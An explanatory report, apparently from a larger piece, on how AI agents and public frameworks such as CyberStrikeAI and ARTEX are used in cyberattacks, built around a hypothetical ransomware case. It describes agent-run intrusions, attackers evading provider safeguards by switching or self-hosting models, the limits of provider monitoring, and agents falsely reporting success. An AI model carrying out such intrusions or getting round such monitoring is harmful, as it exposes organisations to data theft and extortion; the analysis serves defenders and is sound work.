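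This is the strongest evidence that agents can stand in for an attacker's skill, and it makes the results of the original trial look old. Between the two tests, the models had improved and an agent had replaced the chatbot, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Better models alone could account for a good part of it. If the length of the cyber tasks they could complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate that Help Net Security reported, models could handle much longer tasks in April 2026 than in August 2025:

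2^(8 ÷ 4.7) = 3.3 times as long

However, no novices took part in the follow-up. The researchers knew the challenges had solutions and could tell when a process was stuck. A real beginner might give up, or believe an agent that wrongly reports success. The simulated systems were also vulnerable and undefended. Sperisen and colleagues say future tests should include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

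Results from security competitions are less favourable to beginners. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from agents, but less-skilled teams did worse with them. The comparison doesn't appear to be randomised, so the teams with agents may also have differed in other ways. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in showing that training still matters.

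*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports more encouraging results for beginners, but it studied only one newcomer to such contests, who already worked in IT. An agent framework gave this person an overview of each problem and seemed to shorten the time they needed to learn.

Solving a challenge may also no longer mean that someone has learned anything. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined six years of student competitions run by Carnegie Mellon University. It found a 43-point gap between students' improvement rates before and after AI tools arrived, and concluded that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. This is bad for education, but an attacker may be able to succeed with the answer alone.

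### Frameworks that anyone can download

Anthropic is largely right that the scaffolding is available to anyone. Several of the operations in its September report used public agent frameworks or software derived from them. Attacks on Japanese organisations that autumn show that one such framework had spread widely.

The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three sets of attackers' servers that researchers at the security company Trend Micro examined. On the first set, an attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an openly available framework for penetration testing, to divide an attack among 44 agents. In a short period in October, the system tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format. The researchers do not say how many it broke into.

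The other two attackers relied less on AI. In one campaign, which lasted 24 days in August and September, a person led the attack and used a model to speed up planning and tool-making. In the other case, an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns since January used AI only to help write the tools. The researchers found no evidence that the three cases shared an operator.

All three looked for familiar weaknesses. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026), whose title refers to another public framework, says that AI has given attackers a bigger workforce but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", and that attackers still get in through outdated systems and configuration mistakes.

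The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September and withdrew the open-source version in November because attackers were misusing it. By then it had more than 1,300 forks, which are copies that other people can develop, and 7,400 stars, which are roughly bookmarks. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent copies were still online. It also describes an attack on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which CyberStrikeAI helped intruders take over whole networks.

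Defenders and curious programmers also download such tools, so forks and stars don't show how many attackers use them. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) gives a better idea of the misuse. It reports that about 1,000 suspected servers had been online since October, most of them hosting AI penetration-testing tools. But one attacker can run many servers, so there may be far fewer than 1,000 attackers.

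Italy's cyber incident response team says such agents let attackers, "even those with little structure", reach a level that used to require skilled operators. The Japanese cases can't confirm this, because nobody has reported how skilled the person behind the 44 agents was. The uniform reports came from the platform, so they are weak evidence about its user.

Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. If so, investigators can't infer from an attack being sophisticated whether an expert or a beginner ran it.

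### Skill in the 832-account study

In its study of banned accounts, Anthropic estimated each user's skill. It reported that the least skilled users had AI help with about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled with about 20.

The number of techniques people asked AI to help with shows how widely they used it, but not how much they could do. A beginner might ask for help with 16 techniques and get none of them to work, while an expert might ask about only the 20 she finds tedious and do another 30 herself.

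Guru and colleagues also compared skill with the risk score. Skill is part of that score, so they first removed it. The correlation between skill and the remaining score was 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of that remaining score's variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

Among these accounts, a user's skill was only weakly related to how worrying the rest of their activity was. A user who seems unskilled may therefore still deserve attention when investigators decide which accounts to look at first.

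The correlation can't show how much uplift AI gave anyone, because uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would have achieved without it. The study observed only what attackers achieved with AI. Suppose a beginner does 45 units of harm with AI and an expert does 50. If the beginner would have done 5 without it and the expert 40, AI added 40 for the beginner and 10 for the expert. But if the beginner could already have done 30 with ready-made tools, and the expert 35, AI added 15 for each. The study's data would be the same in both cases.

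The way accounts entered the study may also have weakened the correlation, because careful experts might avoid a ban or leave too little detail for Anthropic to classify. Anthropic had to estimate skill partly from AI-assisted activity, so it may have mistaken some beginners with competent agents for experts.

Guru and colleagues add that the ranking of accounts hardly changed when they left skill out of the score. Skill was one of several factors that shared 35 of the 100 points, so removing it was unlikely to change the order much. The result shows that skill was not driving the high scores, but it is weak evidence about whether attackers need skill.

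Guru and colleagues found that more low- and mid-skill users turned to AI for live operations in the second half of the year, but they don't say how many did so or how often they succeeded.

### Attackers who were already capable

The best-known cases mostly did not involve beginners. GTG-20006 is an espionage group, and even the two undergraduates in GTG-10007 were studying computing. The hacktivist GTG-50029 is a better example of AI expanding one person's capabilities. Anthropic presents the case as a low-level hacktivist becoming an advanced threat, but doesn't report what this person could do before using Claude.

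The clearest example of a beginner is the seller who depended on Claude to write ransomware, but his case doesn't show that he could have run an intrusion.

Published cases also leave out beginners who failed. If 500 beginners each use an agent to attack a company and five break in, a threat report may describe those five. Readers would see the same five cases if only ten beginners had tried, though the success rate would be 50% instead of 1%.

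Anthropic says that none of the operations it reported depended on an entirely new technique, which is a reason to doubt that AI has given attackers powers nobody had before. Beginners could still be becoming more dangerous, because they don't need new techniques if an agent can use the old ones for them.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) looked at ordinary criminals rather than notable ones, drawing on more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels. It found that AI was not widely helping people overcome a lack of skill. Those who gained from coding assistants were largely skilled already and used them to check for errors or look up code. Beginners found ready-made scripts more useful than vibe coding.

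The forum posts also suggest that many newcomers valued the friendships and sense of identity that came with learning to hack as much as the knowledge itself. A model that answers technical questions doesn't replace those social benefits.

This is good evidence about forum users up to early 2026, but it doesn't cover state groups or serious organised crime, and it predates the attacks on Japan. A downloadable agent framework is a ready-made tool, so beginners who prefer such tools may adopt it more readily than they took up writing programs with a chatbot. Hughes and colleagues considered a packaged "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box" possible, but found little sign of widespread technical disruption at the time.

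### Novices, experts and marginal targets

People often confuse three claims about how AI affects attackers: that it makes novices capable, that it makes experts faster, and that it makes more targets worth attacking.

The claim about experts has the best support. The forum posts, the Hack The Box contest and Anthropic's cases all suggest that AI does useful work for capable people, though none gives a reliable figure for the time saved. The RAND trial fits less well, since its technical participants seemed to gain less than its novices.

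The claim about novices was weak in 2025 and is much more plausible now. The RAND follow-up shows that an agent can do tasks that nearly all the human participants failed. But measuring how much of that ability novices can use would require a trial in which real novices use current agents against defended systems.

AI agents can make more targets worth attacking even if nobody becomes more skilled. Suppose a bakery would pay $20,000 to keep its stolen files private, and an attack has a 2% chance of ending in payment. The expected payoff is $400. Doing it by hand would take a criminal 20 hours, which costs him $1,000 if he values his time at $50 an hour, so the attack isn't worth it. With an agent, he would need $30 in model fees and one hour of his time, for a total of $80, so it is. A bigger company that would pay $200,000 would be worth attacking even by hand, assuming the same odds and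 hours, because the expected payoff would be $4,000.

| Target | Expected payoff | Profit by hand (cost $1,000) | Profit with an agent (cost $80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | $400 | −$600 | $320 |
| Marlow Kitchens | $4,000 | $3,000 | $3,920 |

Working by hand, the criminal covers his costs only if the victim would pay at least $50,000 ($1,000 ÷ 0.02). With the agent, $4,000 is enough ($80 ÷ 0.02). Marlow was worth attacking either way, but the bakery is worth attacking only with the agent. Every company that would pay between $4,000 and $50,000 has become a possible target, even though the criminal has learned nothing new and no victim pays more than before.

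The attack can also be profitable if the agent is much less skilled than he is. If its chance of success were only 0.5%, his expected payoff from the bakery would fall to $100, which still leaves him an expected profit of $20.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to software flaws. In its model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Suppose 40 companies use the same old stock program as Marlow, and an attacker could use a flaw in it to make $500 from each, or $20,000 in all. If an expert's search costs $60,000, the attack loses money. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the attacker makes $15,000. AI therefore removes some of the protection that rare software had because it was unprofitable to attack.

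*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a campaign that began on 25 September 2026, in which one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies. The model fees came to about $5,000, or roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per breach. A person spending one hour on each site would have needed 30 working weeks. The fees don't include the hacker's own time or any servers, and they don't show how skilled the hacker was.

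The campaign is good evidence that intrusion attempts have become cheap, but weaker evidence that attackers profit from targets they used to ignore. It mainly targeted online stores, but the known victims include the farm equipment maker Deere, which was already large enough to be worth attacking. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) notes that Reuters, which broke the story, could not determine whether the breaches led to data theft, so it is unclear whether the hacker earned back the $5,000.

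## What AI companies and defenders can see and stop

If the gang that attacked Marlow Kitchens used a commercial AI model to prepare, the model's provider had a record of every request before the accounts clerk got her email. Marlow's own logs recorded what happened once the gang was inside its network, but probably not that an AI was doing it.

### Who can see which stage

The table shows what each side could see if the gang had used one company's model throughout.

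| Part of the attack | What the AI company can see | What Marlow can see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company | Questions about Marlow | Usually nothing |
| Preparing servers and malware | The instructions and the code | Nothing |
| Emailing the clerk | The draft, and the sending if an agent does it | The email |
| Moving through the network | The agent's commands and their results | Log entries and alerts |
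| Copying the data | The agent's commands and their results | Traffic leaving the network |
| Reading the files, setting the ransom | Any file the model reads | The ransom note |

When an attacker uses a model only for advice, the AI company can't see what happens after the attacker copies the text out of the chat. Anthropic has the same problem with covert propaganda campaigns, which it may notice while people are planning and writing them but can't follow once they go live. But an agent in Marlow's network has to send the output of each command back to the model, so the AI company sees more of an attack when the attacker hands over more of the work.

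Each AI company sees only the activity on its own service. According to Otto, Google's exploit_agent case involved both leading models and locally run ones, so no single AI company could have followed all of it. A group can also avoid AI companies altogether by running its own model. ITPro describes a group linked to China that did this on hijacked cloud systems during a campaign against American medical facilities.

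AI models need computing power, and using it can expose the attacker. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an attacker who used a leaked token to set up AI services and powerful computers at a victim's expense, then tried to get more. An unexpected bill may be the victim's first sign of such an attack.

ARTEX, an openly available agent framework released in July 2026, shows how little one AI company may see. It has no model of its own, so each user connects one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers mostly connected Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek. American AI companies would have seen little of those attacks. DeepSeek may have records of people who used its online service, but not of anyone who ran a downloaded copy of its models.

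Microsoft sees such attacks from the victims' side because many organisations use its cloud accounts and security software. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used the ARTEX framework to search public code for the secret keys of business applications. Their agents then used those applications to act inside the organisations that owned them. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including Salt Typhoon, that used the framework to speed up work they already did, such as exploring networks and attacking passwords. These findings are useful because they don't depend on an AI company's records of its own users, but they are weaker evidence of who made the decisions.

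Google can combine evidence from investigations at victim organisations, its tracking of attackers and activity on its own platforms. According to CyberInsider, Google's September findings drew on all three.

Records of an attack don't help if nobody reads them in time. OpenAI had detailed records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but it did not notice suspicious activity until three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

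### How AI companies respond

Anthropic bans accounts that it catches misusing its models and shares what it learns with authorities and other companies. Guru and colleagues mention automatic screening by classifiers, which sort activity by type, and probes, which check the model's internal workings for signs of misuse. On its most capable models, Anthropic also blocks some requests as they arrive, including those to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program to keep using the models for risky but legitimate work.

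These measures work at different speeds. Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of GTG-1002's espionage campaign, but suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took over one victim's cloud environment in about three hours. A ban that comes days later can't help that victim, though it does more against long-running work, such as GTG-10007's round-the-clock search for software flaws. Only blocking requests as they arrive is fast enough to stop a three-hour intrusion, but it leaves the least time to judge what the user is doing.

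A ban also doesn't remove malware the attacker has already finished, and the attacker can return with a stolen key or switch to another model. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind the leading ones, as AISI's tests suggested, safeguards on the leading models keep a new ability from a determined attacker for only about that long. Defenders can still use those months to find and fix flaws.

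### Testers and thieves

A penetration tester and a thief may both ask an agent to check whether the technician's password opens Marlow's payroll server. The tester has Marlow's permission, but the two requests look the same. This is called the dual-use problem. An AI company that refused all such requests would also refuse the people who find weaknesses before criminals do.

Even an accurate filter would block many honest users, because there are so many more of them. Suppose a company gets a million security-related requests, of which 1,000 come from attackers. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

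Attackers' requests flagged: 1,000 × 95% = 950

Honest requests flagged: 999,000 × 1% = 9,990

Only about 9% of the flagged requests come from attackers. The company might accept many false alarms to stop ransomware, which few honest people need to write. The same error rate for network scans would make the model much less useful to defenders, because testers run scans all the time.

Intent is even harder to judge when the work is split into small tasks. System administrators list machines, check what an account is allowed to do and copy folders every day. The same tasks are criminal when they're part of a plan to steal, but no one can see that plan from a single task. Agent frameworks split up work anyway, so the problem arises even when the attacker isn't trying to hide anything.

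Looking at the tasks together helps. Suppose there is one attacker for every 1,000 honest users, and each of ten tasks is twice as common among attackers. After one task, the odds that the user is an attacker are still only 1 to 500. If the tasks are independent, then after all ten the odds are:

2¹⁰ to 1,000 = 1,024 to 1,000

These odds are about even, so the account deserves a closer look. The true odds would be lower, though, because real tasks are not independent. An administrator moving a company to new servers, for example, may need all ten.

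The techniques that the most dangerous users ask for rarely identify them as dangerous, so Anthropic is developing ways to detect how an agent links its steps, for example when it works through a long sequence by itself or changes direction in response to what it finds. A security tester's agent does this too, so Anthropic would still need to know who is using the agent.

Verified access answers that question, but it can't guarantee what a person will do once they have it. For example, requiring a history of reporting security flaws would not have excluded the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have collected rewards from extorted companies. Attackers also have reason to steal verified accounts.

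### Why Anthropic found no attacks with its strongest models

The attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Up to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos.

Anthropic says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may have tried it, been refused and gone back to a model more useful to them. They may also have had no need for a stronger model, since they broke into many organisations with the older ones.

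Restricted access is another likely reason. Anthropic released Mythos only in April, and it studied the model's hacking abilities through Project Glasswing before making it widely available, so attackers had less time and fewer accounts. GTG-50020 failed every time it tried to reach an unreleased Claude model. However, Anthropic's report includes one case in which somebody misused a Fable or Mythos-class model for illicit distillation, which means training another model on its answers without permission.

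Anthropic may also have missed some attacks. If it had a 50% chance of detecting each operation, it would miss all of them 25% of the time if there were two, but only about 0.1% of the time if there were ten (0.5¹⁰). If the chance were only 10%, it would miss all ten 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Nobody knows the real detection rate, because Anthropic can't count the operations it missed.

The result is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals were not using these models on a large scale, but weak evidence about a few careful groups, which are the most likely to get access. It doesn't show how well the safeguards work, because limited access could have produced the same result. The number of attempts the safeguards blocked on each model would help show whether the safeguards or limited access explains it.

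### Fast but noisy

ARTEX is fast but noisy, like the other autonomous tools Google has studied. The FBI reports that ARTEX produces a lot of traffic that may set off alerts, but that some intrusions went from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

An intruder's behavior can also suggest that an agent is at work. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, lists three signs: fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered credentials. A conventional scanner is also fast, but it doesn't adapt like this. A victim who sees all three signs has good reason to suspect an agent, but still can't tell which model is behind it.

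The FBI also published network addresses linked to the attacks, the kind of evidence critics said was missing from Anthropic's GTG-1002 report. The FBI warns defenders to check the addresses before blocking them, because an address that an attacker rented from a cloud company may later belong to a harmless business.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says that an alert can arrive in seconds but "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour" (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*).

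Suppose an alarm goes off at Marlow ten minutes into an attack. The person on duty reads it 20 minutes later, and the directors take another hour to agree to disconnect the order system. By then the agent has had 90 minutes. Marlow would stop an agent that needs three hours halfway through, but one that needs 40 minutes would already have stolen the data.

The FBI recommends automating the most important responses, so that software cancels stolen credentials and isolates affected machines at once, and people review its decisions afterwards. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends choosing in advance who can carry out approved and tested responses. Doing so would save Marlow the hour of discussion, but somebody would still have to read the alarm.

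Automatic responses are faster, but false alarms make them disruptive. If the software wrongly disconnects Marlow's order system for half an hour four times a month, the company loses two hours of business. Blocking one clerk's password by mistake does much less harm, so it makes sense to start by automating the steps that do little harm and are easy to reverse.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) notes in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. Part of the reason is probably the cost of mistakes, since Marlow pays for a crashed server whether the gang's agent or Marlow's own agent crashed it.

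In the ARTEX attacks that the FBI describes, security software automatically blocked the agents' attempts to move to the servers that manage a network's user accounts. But the agents also looked for Windows machines without such software, so a company that protects most of its computers may still be vulnerable.

### What the defensive advice covers

On 30 October 2026, Google's threat analysts and incident responders published *ARTEX and Friends*, a guide to repairing and protecting systems against "machine-speed intrusions". CISA listed it as a resource a month later, alongside its own advice. In CISA's view, agent frameworks let attackers work faster, against more organisations and by more routes, without changing their methods or the weaknesses they exploit. Most of CISA's advice is therefore familiar, but companies have less time to act on it.

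To prevent the first break-in, CISA advises organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security fixes promptly and use login checks that a fake web page can't capture. Those login checks would help against callers who pose as IT support to steal login details, but they would not have protected Marlow's clerk, because her attachment ran a program without asking for her password.

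The advice on movement inside the network would have helped Marlow more. CISA recommends giving each account only the permissions it needs and dividing the network into separate parts, so that an intruder on the clerk's computer can't easily reach the payroll server. The FBI also recommends replacing permanent credentials for software and machines with ones that expire quickly. A credential that expires after an hour is of little use to an intruder who finds it the next day, although an AI agent might use it within seconds of finding it.

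To catch the theft itself, CISA recommends watching for unusual outgoing traffic and keeping logs on a separate, protected system. None of this affects the gang's preparation or its reading of the stolen files, which happen on the attackers' own computers. AI companies, hosting companies and the police have a better chance of disrupting those stages.

The FBI also suggests repairing faults in a different order. Agents can quickly combine several minor faults into a route to an important system, so a company that fixes only the faults rated most severe may leave that route open. If the gang needs three minor faults to get from the clerk's computer to Marlow's payroll, fixing any one of them closes that route. This is the old logic of the kill chain, but closing one route protects Marlow less than it used to, because an agent can look for another with little effort.

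It is hard to tell how well the advice works, because outsiders lack the figures to compare organisations that followed it with those that did not. CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents involving agent frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of essential services. According to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

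Roth goes further than the agencies and argues for "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what attackers can reach to what people need for their work. Agents make more targets worth attacking, so a company like Marlow can no longer safely forget about an old website. If Marlow takes its old stock program off the internet, no agent can attack it from there, regardless of its model or speed. However, staff will no longer be able to check the stock from home.
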